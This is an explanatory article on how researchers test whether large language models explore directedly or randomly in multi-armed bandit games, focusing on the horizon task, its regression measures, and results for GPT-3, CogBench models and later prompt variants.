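# Testing large language model agents for directed and random exploration

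## Exploration, bandits and language models as players

Anyone who repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality must balance exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence. Exploration means trying another option, which may reduce the immediate reward but may improve later choices. Psychologists call exploration directed when it favours an option because less is known about it. Random exploration makes choices more variable, so the chooser sometimes passes over the option that looks best. Since 2022, researchers have tested large language models on the games psychologists use to tell these two kinds of exploration apart in people.

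Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, illustrate the trade-off with a diner choosing between a dish she already likes and one she has never tasted, which might be better or much worse. If she is staying in the city for months, she can order a good discovery many times, but it is worth almost nothing if she flies home in the morning. The number of choices still to come is called the horizon, and a longer horizon makes information more valuable.

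A diner learns only about the dish she orders. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) makes the same point about a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but not to the alternatives. Each decision affects both the immediate reward and what the decision maker will know the next time.

### The bandit game

The multi-armed bandit reduces this problem to a game. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In each of T rounds, the player picks one of K arms and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's reward distribution. The player does not know the arms' average rewards and can learn about them only by picking arms. In some versions, an arm gives one point with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing, while in others it gives a number of points that varies around an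 average.

Researchers score play by regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses a game with five buttons as its arms. One button pays a point with probability 0.6, and the other four pay a point with probability 0.4. A player who presses buttons at random picks a worse button in four rounds out of five on average and loses an expected 0.2 points each time, so the expected regret over 100 rounds is 16 points. Only the experimenter can calculate regret, because the player doesn't know the payoff probabilities.

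Regret and total reward measure how well a player did, but they are poor guides to how the player explored, and in short games they are also noisy. With 100 rounds and 10 or 20 repetitions per condition, Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not separate good players from bad ones by reward alone, so they had to look at the players' choices.

### Rules for choosing

Computer scientists have worked out rules for playing bandits, and psychologists use several of them as models of how people explore.

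The greedy rule picks the arm with the highest average so far, and it does not explore at all. Suppose it starts the five-button game with one press of each button. If the best button happens to pay nothing and any other button pays, the best button's average is zero and stays zero, because the rule never presses it again. That happens in about 35% of games, and further games go wrong later. In 1,000 games that Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated, the greedy rule never touched the best button in the second half of the game in 48% of cases. (Language models often settle early in a similar way, which a later section takes up.)

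Epsilon-greedy is a simple fix for this. With a small probability ε it picks any arm at random, and otherwise it is greedy. This is a crude form of random exploration. The random picks ignore past results, so they are as likely to land on an arm that has failed fifty times as on one that hasn't been tried since the first round.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total:

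average reward + √(C/n)

Here n is the number of times the player has tried the arm, and C is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so an arm loses this advantage once the player knows it well. UCB is a form of directed exploration and uses randomness only to break ties.

In Thompson sampling, the player represents its beliefs about each arm's average payoff as a probability distribution. It draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. When the player knows little, the distributions are wide, so the draws and the choices vary a lot. As evidence comes in, the distributions narrow and the choices become more consistent.

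Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, classify Thompson sampling as a form of random exploration that increases with the total uncertainty of the options. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* also treats it as a refined form of random exploration. Luo and colleagues describe random exploration slightly differently, as noisier choice that depends less on the options' expected value or uncertainty, and Thompson sampling fits that description less well. Under all of these definitions, random exploration appears as variability in choice without a consistent preference for the unknown.

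Psychologists need one more rule, because people rarely follow any of these exactly. The softmax rule turns estimated values into choice probabilities. In the notation of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, the probability of choosing arm k is

P(k) = exp(βQₖ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ)

where Qₖ is the player's estimate of what arm k pays and the sum runs over all the arms. The parameter β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 every arm is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches greedy choice. Unlike epsilon-greedy, softmax makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. It is a form of random exploration, and it takes no account of how often the player has tried each arm.

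The table shows how the rules differ for two slot machines, A and B, that each pay one point or nothing. It gives the calculated probability that each rule picks B for three records of past play. Epsilon is 0.1, β is 10 and C is 1. Thompson sampling starts from the belief that every payoff rate is equally likely, and a coin toss breaks ties.

| Rule | A paid 10 of 16, B paid 8 of 16 | A paid 10 of 16, B paid 2 of 4 | A paid 8 of 16, B paid 2 of 4 |
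|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Softmax | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Thompson sampling | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| UCB | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, machine B looks worse, but four of the five rules still pick it at least some of the time, so a single choice of B is not enough to identify the rule. The last column is more informative. The two machines there have paid equally well and differ only in that less is known about B. UCB picks B every time, while the random rules, including Thompson sampling, pick each machine half the time.

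### Seeking and wandering

Counting how often a player passes over the best-looking option cannot show that the player is trying to learn. A player who gives up reward in order to learn picks the options she knows least about, does so while she still has choices left in which to use the knowledge, and stops at the last choice. A player who strays from the best-looking option at random will also sometimes pick unfamiliar options, but will return just as readily to options that have already proved bad, and may keep doing so when there is nothing left to gain.

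Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the standard results for regret over T rounds with K arms. Under UCB and Thompson sampling, regret grows at most in proportion to √(KT log T), while under epsilon-greedy it grows as T^(2/3) even with the best setting of ε. If a game lengthens from a thousand rounds to a million, the bound for UCB and Thompson sampling rises about 45-fold, and regret under epsilon-greedy rises about 100-fold. Thompson sampling does well despite being random because its randomness fades as uncertainty falls, whereas epsilon-greedy keeps pressing arms at random even when little uncertainty about them remains.

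People explore in both ways, and experiments can separate the two. Tomov and colleagues gave 31 people a two-armed game in which labels showed whether each arm paid a fixed or varying amount. When one arm was fixed and the other varied, players chose the varying arm more often than its payoffs justified, as directed exploration predicts. When both arms varied, players followed the difference in value somewhat less closely than when both were fixed, as random exploration predicts. This second effect was weak in so small a sample (p = 0.07), but it agreed with earlier runs of the same experiment. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic pulses to inhibit a region at the front of the brain. Directed exploration fell while random exploration did not change, which is hard to explain if the two are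 the same tendency.

Random exploration is harder to measure than directed exploration because researchers usually identify it as the variability left after a model has accounted for value and information, and a better model might find a pattern in that variability. Luo and colleagues tested this on 1,392 people who had played the horizon task, a two-armed bandit described in the next section. They trained several kinds of neural network to predict people's choices, since a flexible network should detect regularities that a simple formula misses. The networks predicted 81% of choices when one choice remained and 73% when six remained, and the gap persisted when the networks were also given each player's identity. People's choices therefore do become less predictable when exploring is worth more. This means people partly regulate their random exploration, which makes it a better strategy than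 epsilon-greedy would suggest, and testers cannot dismiss every noisy choice as a lapse of attention.

### How a language model plays

A language model plays a bandit through text. The experimenter gives it a prompt containing the rules of the game, the goal and the record of past rounds, and the model replies with the name of an arm. The experimenter's program draws a reward for that arm, adds the choice and the reward to the record, and sends the updated prompt for the next round. Zhang and colleagues, for example, listed past choices and rewards in JSON, a structured text format, and then asked for the next choice.

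The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same throughout the game, and the model has no memory of earlier rounds beyond what the prompt contains. Researchers call learning from the prompt in this way in-context learning. Some earlier work had trained networks specifically on records of bandit play. Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked whether general-purpose models explore without such training, and most of the tests that follow address the same question. The method is simple but requires many queries, because each round needs its own. Running a 100-round game 20 times takes 2,000 queries for a single wording of the prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent about 200,000 queries to GPT-3.5 alone.

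Language models add a second temperature to the experiment, which is easy to confuse with the first. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the sampling temperature. This is the softmax formula again, applied to tokens instead of arms. When τ is zero, the software picks the most likely token. The experimenter sets τ before the game starts, whereas an analyst estimates the inverse temperature β afterwards from the arms the model chose. β measures how closely those choices followed the arms' estimated values.

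Sampling temperature and the randomness of a model's choices need not rise and fall together. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one arm's label, its choices hardly vary even at a sampling temperature of 1. Choices can also look random at a sampling temperature of zero. In the five-button game with the plainest prompt, GPT-4, a model from 2023, picked a button with the best average in only 52% of rounds at temperature zero and 46% at temperature 1. Each figure rests on ten games, so the difference between them means little. But at temperature zero the software was adding no randomness, so the departures from the best-looking button had to come from how the model used the prompt. A softmax rule fitted to those games might well give a low inverse temperature, which a reader could mistake for a sampling setting.

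How the model answers also matters. In the simplest set-up, it names an arm immediately. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model is told to write out its reasoning first, as when Zhang and colleagues told their models to think out loud before choosing. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini, is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, whether or not the prompt requests one. Many reasoning models also have an effort setting that controls how long they reason.

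In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) compared single-token answers, short chains of thought and reasoning models at low and high effort. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three do so half the time. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. This let the researchers separate losses from testing the wrong buttons from losses due to misreading the results. Across eight models, more reasoning cut the losses from misreading by 10.9 percentage points and the losses from poor testing by only 3.0. Several models read the evidence at least as well as people did, but all of them chose worse tests.

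This suggests that longer reasoning helps a model use evidence more than it helps the model gather it. It does not establish how reasoning affects exploration in a bandit, because testing a button in this game carried no reward or penalty, and the best policy was to keep testing the button most likely to be the biased one. A test of directed exploration has to measure the reward players give up to learn something, and the players in this game never had to give up any.

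## How the horizon task separates directed from random exploration

In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore–exploit dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) designed the horizon task, a bandit game in which players sometimes have to give up points to learn something and the experimenter controls how useful the learning is. Thirty-one students at Princeton University each played 320 games.

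Every game has a new pair of slot machines. One machine pays 40 or 60 points on average, and the other machine's average differs by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points. Single payouts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 8 points. Players learned from the instructions that the averages stay fixed within a game and that one machine is always better. Past payouts stayed on the screen, so players did not have to remember them.

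Each game starts with four forced choices, in which the player must play the machine marked on the screen. The player then makes one free choice in half the games and six in the other half. The two kinds of game come in mixed order, and empty spaces on the screen show from the start how many choices remain.

### What the forced choices control

In an ordinary bandit task, players choose which machine to learn about. They return to the machine that pays well, so they soon know more about the machine that looks better than about the other one. When a player switches to the other machine, an analyst cannot tell whether she wanted to learn about it or made a noisy choice.

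Zajkowski and colleagues measured this overlap in their own run of the task. Just before the first free choice, there was almost no correlation between which machine was better and which one the player had seen more often. A positive correlation quickly appeared once players were choosing freely.

The forced choices prevent the overlap because the experimenter decides how often the player sees each machine, regardless of what it pays. In equal games, the player sees each machine twice. A player who seeks information then has no reason to prefer either machine, so choosing the one with the lower average counts as noise. In unequal games, the player sees one machine once and the other three times. A player who seeks information should favour the machine seen once, because there is more to learn about it.

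Four payouts are only a rough guide to which machine is better. When the true gap is 4 points, the worse machine shows the higher average in about 31% of equal games. If the five gaps are equally common, a player who never explores and always picks the machine with the higher observed average will still pick the worse machine in about 11% of equal games. Researchers who report "lower-average" choices should therefore state whether they mean the observed averages or the true ones.

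### One choice left or six

The number of free choices affects how useful information is. In a simplified example, one machine always gives 50 points. The other also always gives the same amount, which is equally likely to be 30 or 62, but the player doesn't know which.

With one choice left, the known machine pays 50 and the unknown one pays 46 on average, so the player should take the known machine. With six choices left, staying with the known machine yields 300. A player who tries the unknown machine first gets one of two results:

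- It pays 62. She stays with it and collects 6 × 62 = 372.
- It pays 30. She goes back to the known machine and collects 30 + 5 × 50 = 280.

The average is 326, which is 26 points better than never trying it. Exploring lowers the average score by 4 points on that choice and raises it by 6 points on each later choice, so in this example it is worthwhile when at least two choices are left. Exploring on the first choice gives the highest average. A player who waits until the second of the six choices averages 320, and one who waits until the last averages 296, which is worse than not exploring.

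Games with one free choice (horizon 1) serve as a baseline. Some people like unfamiliar options and others avoid them, whether or not they can use what they learn. Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, point out that subtracting behaviour at horizon 1 from behaviour at a longer horizon removes these stable preferences and each person's ordinary level of noise, leaving the change that depends on having more choices to come.

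Researchers base the standard measures on the first free choice alone, because short and long games have by then given the player the same kind of evidence and differ only in the number of choices left. From the second free choice on, the player's own decisions have shaped what she knows, so reward and information are confounded again. Zajkowski and colleagues found that players chose both less-seen and lower-paying machines less often as the long games went on, but they could not tell which kind of exploration had fallen. Someone testing a language model therefore needs only one query per game to measure exploration, provided the prompt makes clear how many choices remain. Later choices are needed only to measure learning and total reward.

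### The choice model

Wilson and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the first free choice. For a left and a right machine, it gives

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + B) / σ))

ΔR is the left machine's average payout so far minus the right machine's. ΔI is +1 if the left machine has been seen less, −1 if the right machine has, and 0 in equal games. The analyst estimates the other three quantities from the choices, separately for each horizon. The information bonus α is the number of points added to a machine's value for being less known. B is the player's bias toward the left or right side, also in points. The decision noise σ sets how loosely choices follow the total, and it acts as the reciprocal of an inverse temperature. Some versions of the formula, including the one in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues, 2025),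 multiply σ by a constant, so noise values from different papers are not always on the same scale.

The information bonus and the decision noise affect choices differently. Take a player with no side bias, no information bonus and a decision noise of 5 points. She picks the less-seen machine 17% of the time when its average is 8 points lower than the other's, and 83% of the time when it is 8 points higher. An information bonus of 8 points raises these figures to 50% and 96%. Doubling the noise to 10 points without a bonus moves them towards 50%, to 31% and 69%. On a graph of choices against reward difference, the bonus shifts the curve sideways and more noise flattens it. Both changes make the player choose the less-seen machine more often when it looks worse, so the experiment also needs games in which it looks better to tell them apart.

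An optimistic player can also look like one who seeks information. Suppose she expects slot machines to pay about 70 points and gives this expectation the weight of one payout. She has seen one machine pay once and another pay three times, and both have averaged 50. Her estimate is (70 + 50) / 2 = 60 for the first machine and (70 + 150) / 4 = 55 for the second. She rates the less-seen machine 5 points higher although she has no interest in learning about it. Zajkowski and colleagues found in their model fits that a higher starting expectation went with a lower information bonus. This trade-off made their estimate of the bonus at horizon 1 less precise, but the change in the bonus between horizons was unrelated to the starting expectation. If the starting expectation is the same in short and long games, comparing them largely removes its effect.

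### How people play

People in the 2014 experiment used both directed and random exploration. In long unequal games, they picked the less-seen machine half the time even when its average was 8 points lower than the other's. Of the 30 players in the analysis, 25 had a higher information bonus at horizon 6 than at horizon 1, and 28 had higher decision noise. Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.0001 for the bonus and p < 0.00000001 for the noise). The noise rose in both equal and unequal games, then fell over the course of the long games.

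For perfect play, Phelps and colleagues give an information bonus of 0 points at horizon 1 and 3 points at horizon 6, with no decision noise at either. The optimal bonus is small because the forced choices have already revealed a good deal, and because one more noisy payout reduces uncertainty much less than in the example of the 30-or-62 machine. By this standard, people tend to overvalue information in this task and add noise that an ideal player would not need. Human results are a benchmark for how people explore, so a language model that differs from them is not necessarily playing badly.

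Later experiments mostly agree on the direction of the effects, but the sizes vary. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, tested 82 students and based their main analysis on simple counts of choices, which correlated strongly with estimates from a logistic model. From horizon 1 to horizon 6, the share of unequal games in which players picked the less-seen machine rose from 51.5% to 54.9%, which was not a significant increase (p = 0.084). The share of equal games in which they picked the lower-paying machine rose from 28.8% to 35.5%, which was significant (p < 0.001). Only 47 of the 82 students picked the less-seen machine more often at horizon 6, and about 41 would be expected to do so by chance.

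Warren and colleagues added games with 11 free choices to a drug study with 22 people. Players chose the lower-value machine in 33% of games at horizon 1, 39% at horizon 6 and 38% at horizon 11, so this simple measure did not rise further after horizon 6. Both increases also appear in data that Luo and colleagues pooled from 1,392 players.

People too can have a low information bonus and still raise it when the horizon is longer. Phelps and colleagues compared nearly 300 younger and older adults. The older adults had a lower information bonus at both horizons, but both groups raised it when the horizon was longer. The older adults started from a stronger reluctance to pick the less-seen machine and adjusted upwards from there, so an analyst who looked only at long games might have wrongly concluded that they do not direct their exploration.

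Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, raise more serious doubts about how reliably the task measures individuals. They tested 236 people, 175 of whom completed a second session six weeks later. On a scale where 1 means that differences between people were perfectly stable, the horizon score for directed exploration was 0.300 and the score for random exploration, measured as following reward less closely, was 0.105. Subtracting one noisy measurement from another produces an even noisier one, so the low stability is partly a result of the design. For the group as a whole, directed exploration rose with horizon in both sessions, but the random exploration effect disappeared in the second. These scores are much better suited to comparing group averages than to ranking individuals.

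Witte and colleagues also analyzed the long games separately and found little preference for the less-seen machine in the first session and none in the second. Their players avoided that machine when they had one choice left and stopped avoiding it when they had six. This change is still a response to the value of information, but calling it "information seeking" overstates it. The students in the 2014 study, whose indifference point was 8 points, did favor the less-known machine, so the increase in this preference with horizon seems to be a more robust finding than its level in long games.

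The game may also offer too little reason to explore. With Witte and colleagues' payouts, one free choice of the less-seen machine in a long game never changed which machine looked better. With the payouts from Zajkowski and colleagues' experiment, it did so in 12.5% of long games. Witte and colleagues also shortened the task to 80 games and hid past payouts, which may have made their measurements less reliable but doesn't affect this calculation. A player can earn close to the maximum without any directed exploration, so total points are almost useless as evidence of it.

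### The regression for language models

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, turned the horizon task into text. The prompt describes a casino with two machines, called J and F, lists four past payouts and states how many rounds remain. The model only reads the results of the forced choices and does not make them itself.

Binz and Schulz analysed the first free choice with two logistic regressions, one for equal games and one for unequal games. Both have the form

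log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ΔR + b₂H + b₃(ΔR × H)

where H can be coded as 0 when one choice is left and 1 when six are left. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, a set of seven psychology experiments for testing language models, use the same method.

In unequal games, P is the probability of picking the less-seen machine, and ΔR is that machine's average reward minus the other's. The horizon coefficient b₂ measures directed exploration. It is positive if, at ΔR = 0, the player picks the less-seen machine more often when more choices remain.

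In equal games, P is the probability of picking machine J, and ΔR is J's average minus F's. The interaction coefficient b₃ measures random exploration in these games. A negative b₃ means that choices follow the reward difference less closely when the horizon is long, as random exploration predicts. Because more exploration makes b₃ lower, readers should check whether published scores have the sign reversed.

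Binz and Schulz also took a positive b₁ in equal games as a sign of rudimentary random exploration. This is a much weaker test, because a positive b₁ shows only that the player tends to pick the machine that has paid more, and a player who never explores does that too. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they tested, showed neither kind of exploration by the two horizon measures.

### Four invented players

Made-up data illustrate the two measures. Each player plays 400 unequal and 400 equal games, half of them at each horizon. One machine's average is always 10 points above the other's, and the less-seen machine is the better one in half of the unequal games. In the columns for unequal games, the first percentage is for games where the less-seen machine looks worse, and the second is for games where it looks better. The column for equal games shows how often the player picks the lower-average machine,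 first with one choice left and then with six.

| Player | Less-seen machine, one choice left | Less-seen machine, six left | Directed (b₂) | Lower-average machine, one left, then six | Random (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores both ways | 20%, 80% | 40%, 80% | 0.49 | 20%, 30% | −0.054 |
| Likes novelty | 55%, 85% | 55%, 85% | 0 | 20%, 20% | 0 |
| Only gets noisier | 20%, 80% | 30%, 70% | 0 | 20%, 30% | −0.054 |
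| Tosses a coin | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 | 50%, 50% | 0 |

Each regression has four coefficients for four percentages, so it fits them exactly and the scores can be calculated by hand. For the player who explores both ways, the log-odds of 20% and 80% in the unequal games with one choice left are −1.39 and 1.39, with a midpoint of 0. With six choices left, the log-odds of 40% and 80% are −0.41 and 1.39, with a midpoint of 0.49. The horizon coefficient is the difference between the midpoints, 0.49.

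In the equal games, this player picks J 20% of the time when J is 10 points worse and 80% of the time when it is 10 points better. The log-odds rise by 2.77 over 20 points, a slope of 0.139 per point. With six choices left, the percentages are 30% and 70%, and the slope is 0.085. The interaction coefficient is 0.085 − 0.139 = −0.054.

At both horizons, the player who likes novelty picks the less-seen machine in 70% of unequal games and has an information bonus of about 12.6 points, more than twice the 5.5 points that the first player reaches at horizon 6. Its score for directed exploration is still zero, because the score measures whether exploration rises when information is worth more. This player favours the less-seen machine just as strongly at the last choice, when information is useless, as it does with five more choices ahead. It does show directed exploration under the wider definition,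 which is favouring an option because less is known about it. A tester who reports only the horizon coefficient would miss this strong preference, so the report should also include the percentages at each horizon.

The coin tosser is the noisiest of the four but scores zero for random exploration. Its choices are equally variable at both horizons, so there is no sign that it uses the variability to explore.

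A null result from a small run is weak evidence about whether a model explores as people do. With 400 unequal games, the first player's horizon coefficient of 0.49 has a standard error of about 0.24, so it is barely significant. With 100 games and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 0.48, and a tester would probably report that the player shows no directed exploration. But this player's overall rate of choosing the less-seen machine rises from 50% to 60%, a bigger change than Sadeghiyeh and colleagues found in people.

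Another weakness of the horizon coefficient is that a change in decision noise alone can move it. In the choice model, the midpoint at each horizon equals the information bonus divided by the decision noise, α/σ. Suppose the player who likes novelty keeps its bonus of 12.6 points but becomes twice as noisy when six choices remain. Its midpoint falls from 0.97 to 0.48, giving a horizon coefficient of −0.48, which wrongly suggests that it values information less at the longer horizon. A player who avoids the less-seen machine by the same 12.6 points would get +0.48 from the same increase in noise and would appear to use directed exploration.

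To guard against this, a tester can calculate the information bonus at each horizon from the regression for unequal games. The bonus is b₀/b₁ with one choice left and (b₀ + b₂)/(b₁ + b₃) with six. In both cases the bonus is the same at the two horizons, so the apparent change in directed exploration disappears. The calculation is unreliable if a player hardly responds to reward, because the divisor is then close to zero.

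## What language models do in the horizon task

Several later studies reuse the casino prompt that Binz and Schulz wrote. It lists each past payout on its own line, in the form "Machine J delivered 15 dollars." It then gives the goal, which is to collect as many dollars as possible in either one more round or six. It ends with a request for a choice and the first word of the answer, "Machine", so the model only has to add a letter.

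In Coda-Forno and colleagues' example for CogBench, machine J has paid 15 and 11 dollars and machine F has paid 37 and 28. This is an equal game, and a model that answers J has picked the machine with the lower average. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (Loya, Sinha and Futrell, 2023) gives an example of an unequal game, in which F has paid 51 dollars once and J has paid 39, 40 and 26. A model that answers F has picked the less-seen machine, but this isn't evidence of information seeking because F also has the higher average. That evidence comes from comparing many such games at the two horizons.

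A short game takes one query and a long one takes six. Running 320 games, as in the original human experiment, takes 1,120 queries, or 320 if the tester only wants the first free choice in each game.

The casino prompt in the text version leaves out two facts that people were told, that the averages stay fixed within a game and that one machine is always better. A player who thinks the payouts may change has less reason to give up reward for information. The prompt also presents the forced choices as the player's own past plays, although the experimenter decided how often each machine came up. People saw the horizon on the screen as a row of empty spaces, but in the prompt it is a single number word near the end. A model that shows no horizon effect may not value information, or it may have given that word little weight.

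### GPT-3 in 2022

Binz and Schulz tested the largest GPT-3 model, Davinci, at a sampling temperature of zero and compared it with people from an earlier experiment. GPT-3's average regret over all choices was 2.72 points, significantly lower than the 3.24 points for people (p < 0.001).

The difference arose in the long games. In the short games, with one choice left, GPT-3 and people did equally well (p = 0.97). On the first of six choices in the long games, people's regret was clearly higher than GPT-3's, which was only slightly above its level in the short games. People then improved more than GPT-3 did, and by the last choice their regret was a little lower than GPT-3's, but not significantly (p = 0.23). People gave up reward early in the long games and got little of it back within six choices, so GPT-3 did better overall by changing its play less.

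The regressions on the first free choice are consistent with this result. In unequal games, GPT-3's horizon coefficient, which measures directed exploration, was −0.15 with a standard error of 0.27 (p = 0.58). The 95% confidence interval, from about −0.68 to 0.38, excludes an effect as large as the 0.49 of the previous section's invented player who explores both ways, but it does not rule out a weak one. GPT-3 showed no sign of directed exploration, but the test could not have detected an effect as small as the rise that Sadeghiyeh and colleagues found in students, which is about 0.14 on the same scale.

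In equal games, the interaction between reward difference and horizon, which measures random exploration, was −0.02 (p = 0.14). If short games are coded 0 and long games 1, the slope was 0.18 per point in short games and 0.16 in long ones. With these slopes and no preference for one letter, GPT-3 would pick the lower-average machine in about 14% of short games and 17% of long ones when the averages differ by 10 points. The change is in the same direction as people's, but it is small and could easily be chance. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 ignored the horizon.

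They did credit GPT-3 with "at least a rudimentary form of random exploration", because the slope of 0.18 was itself clearly positive. But a greedy player, who never explores, would show an even steeper slope, so steep that the regression could not give it a finite value.

A player can have a shallow slope like GPT-3's without making any random choices. For example, it could compare only the latest payout from each machine and pick the higher one. The machine with the higher latest payout usually, but not always, has the higher average. With the payouts of the 2014 experiment, this player's choices in equal games have a slope of about 0.2 per point of difference in averages, close to GPT-3's. Nothing shows that GPT-3 used this rule, but its answers at temperature zero were deterministic. When it chose the machine with the lower average, the cause was therefore more likely a similar regularity,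 such as misreading an average or favouring one letter, than a strategy of varying its choices.

In unequal games, GPT-3 also strongly favoured the machine it had seen three times, even when there was no reason to prefer it. Binz and Schulz suspect that this bias comes partly from its training. A model trained to predict the next word learns that recent phrases are likely to reappear, and in an unequal game one machine's name appears three times as often as the other's. People also repeat themselves in many tasks, but in the horizon task other motives seem to outweigh this habit.

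A bias against the less-seen machine does not by itself rule out directed exploration. The older adults in Phelps and colleagues' study had this bias, but they avoided the machine less when the horizon was longer. GPT-3 showed no sign of doing so.

### Above human reward, with little exploration

GPT-3's result could have been peculiar to that model. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the same prompt to 35 models, again at temperature zero and with single-token answers. Their main comparison covers seven well-known models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70. They scaled every score so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches the average person.

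All of these models except Google's text-bison earned more than people. Yet they showed little exploration of either kind, apart from LLaMA-2-70-chat, which showed more random exploration than people did. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models earned their high scores mainly through exploitation.

In the 2014 experiment, the two machines' mean payouts differ by 14.8 points on average, so a player who picks at random loses half of that, 7.4 points per choice, compared with always picking the better machine. A greedy player loses much less. It has seen only four payouts before its first free choice and sometimes picks the worse machine, but mostly when the two are nearly equal and the mistake loses few points. On that first choice it loses an expected 0.69 points in equal games and 0.87 in unequal ones, or 0.78 overall. It loses slightly less on later choices because it has seen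 more payouts.

Over six choices, then, even perfect exploration could add less than 5 points to the greedy player's total, in a game where the better machine yields about 344.

The table puts this on the CogBench scale. Binz and Schulz reported the losses for people and GPT-3, and the others are calculated from the 2014 payouts. The comparison assumes that Binz and Schulz used the same payouts.

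| Player | Points lost per choice | Score (random play = 0, people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 7.4 | 0 |
| Always picks the less-seen machine | 7.4 | 0 |
| People | 3.24 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2.72 | 1.1 |
| Greedy player | at most 0.78 | at least 1.6 |

The player who seeks only information earns no more than one who picks at random, because the forced choices ensure that the number of times a machine has been played is unrelated to how well it pays. The greedy player, who never explores, gets the highest score in the table. A model can beat people on this task just by choosing the machine with the higher average payout so far more consistently than they do.

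GPT-3 lost more than three times as much reward as the greedy player would have, so it must have passed over the better-looking machine fairly often. Those choices reduced its reward, and they were about as common when it had no later choices in which to use what it learned. Tests that count deviations from the best-looking option would record them as exploration.

Meta made LLaMA-2-70-chat by training LLaMA-2-70 further for conversation, partly on human feedback. The two models performed similarly across the benchmark but differed markedly in random exploration, which their rewards alone would not show.

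That exception is weak evidence, though. CogBench runs 100 simulations per model by default. If each is one game and half of the games are unequal, the horizon coefficient is estimated from about 50 choices. For the invented player who explores both ways, its standard error would be about 0.68, which is larger than the effect. The measure of random exploration is estimated from equally few games. With ten behavioural measures for each of 35 models, chance alone should produce a few scores well above the human level. LLaMA-2-70-chat also played at temperature zero, so its high score cannot have come from sampling noise, and Coda-Forno and colleagues do not explain the score.

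Of the 35 models, 24 belong to the LLaMA-2 family according to Coda-Forno and colleagues' list, and many are versions of the same model adjusted to read longer texts, so the 35 results are not independent tests. GPT-4, Claude-1 and LLaMA-2-70 come from three different companies, so their shared lack of exploration is better evidence that the pattern was widespread in 2023 than the total number of models.

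### When the regret curve looks human

Loya and colleagues objected that Binz and Schulz had used only one prompt and one temperature. In 2023 they repeated the experiment on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. They also changed the end of the prompt. One version asked for step-by-step reasoning before the choice. Another, which they call Quasi-CoT, ended with "Thinking step by step I choose Machine", so the model had to choose without first writing out any reasoning.

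Loya and colleagues concluded that language models show a human-like trade-off between exploration and exploitation "after simple adjustments to the prompt". This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but it is based on a different measure, average regret over the six free choices of a long game. People's regret starts high and falls, as it would if they explored first and exploited later. The models' regret fell in a similar way with higher temperatures or altered prompts.

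Regret can fall for many reasons. Any player who pays attention to payouts, even a greedy one, tends to choose better as they accumulate. In one condition, Loya and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo to base its choice on the average payouts and gave it the necessary arithmetic. Although this was an instruction to exploit, regret fell steadily over the game, to below the human level.

Raising the temperature made the curve steeper because it increased regret at the start of long games, which left more room for improvement. But all three models also had their lowest regret at temperature zero in short games, where only one choice was left, so higher temperatures made choices worse there too. A player who explores at random should become noisier mainly when the horizon is long, but these models seem to have become noisier in both short and long games, as one would expect when the experimenter applies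 the setting to every query.

Loya and colleagues also chose temperatures that favour their conclusion. When they compared prompts, they ran each model at the temperature that had given the steepest fall in regret in long games (0.5 for one model and 1.0 for the other two), so any steep fall in that comparison is partly a result of this selection.

The closest match to people was gpt-3.5-turbo with the Quasi-CoT prompt. With the original prompt, this model had done better than people in short games, and Quasi-CoT raised regret for all the models. So the model probably came to resemble people at least partly by making more mistakes. Loya and colleagues suggest that people may likewise be unable to process all the information before they choose. That is plausible, but it explains why players make errors, and a player who makes errors isn't necessarily exploring.

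Loya and colleagues had to drop the chain-of-thought condition for text-davinci-002, the same model generation that Binz and Schulz had tested, because the model failed to state its choice at the end of a chain of thought. The human-like slope they report for this model under an altered prompt must therefore come from Quasi-CoT rather than from reasoning.

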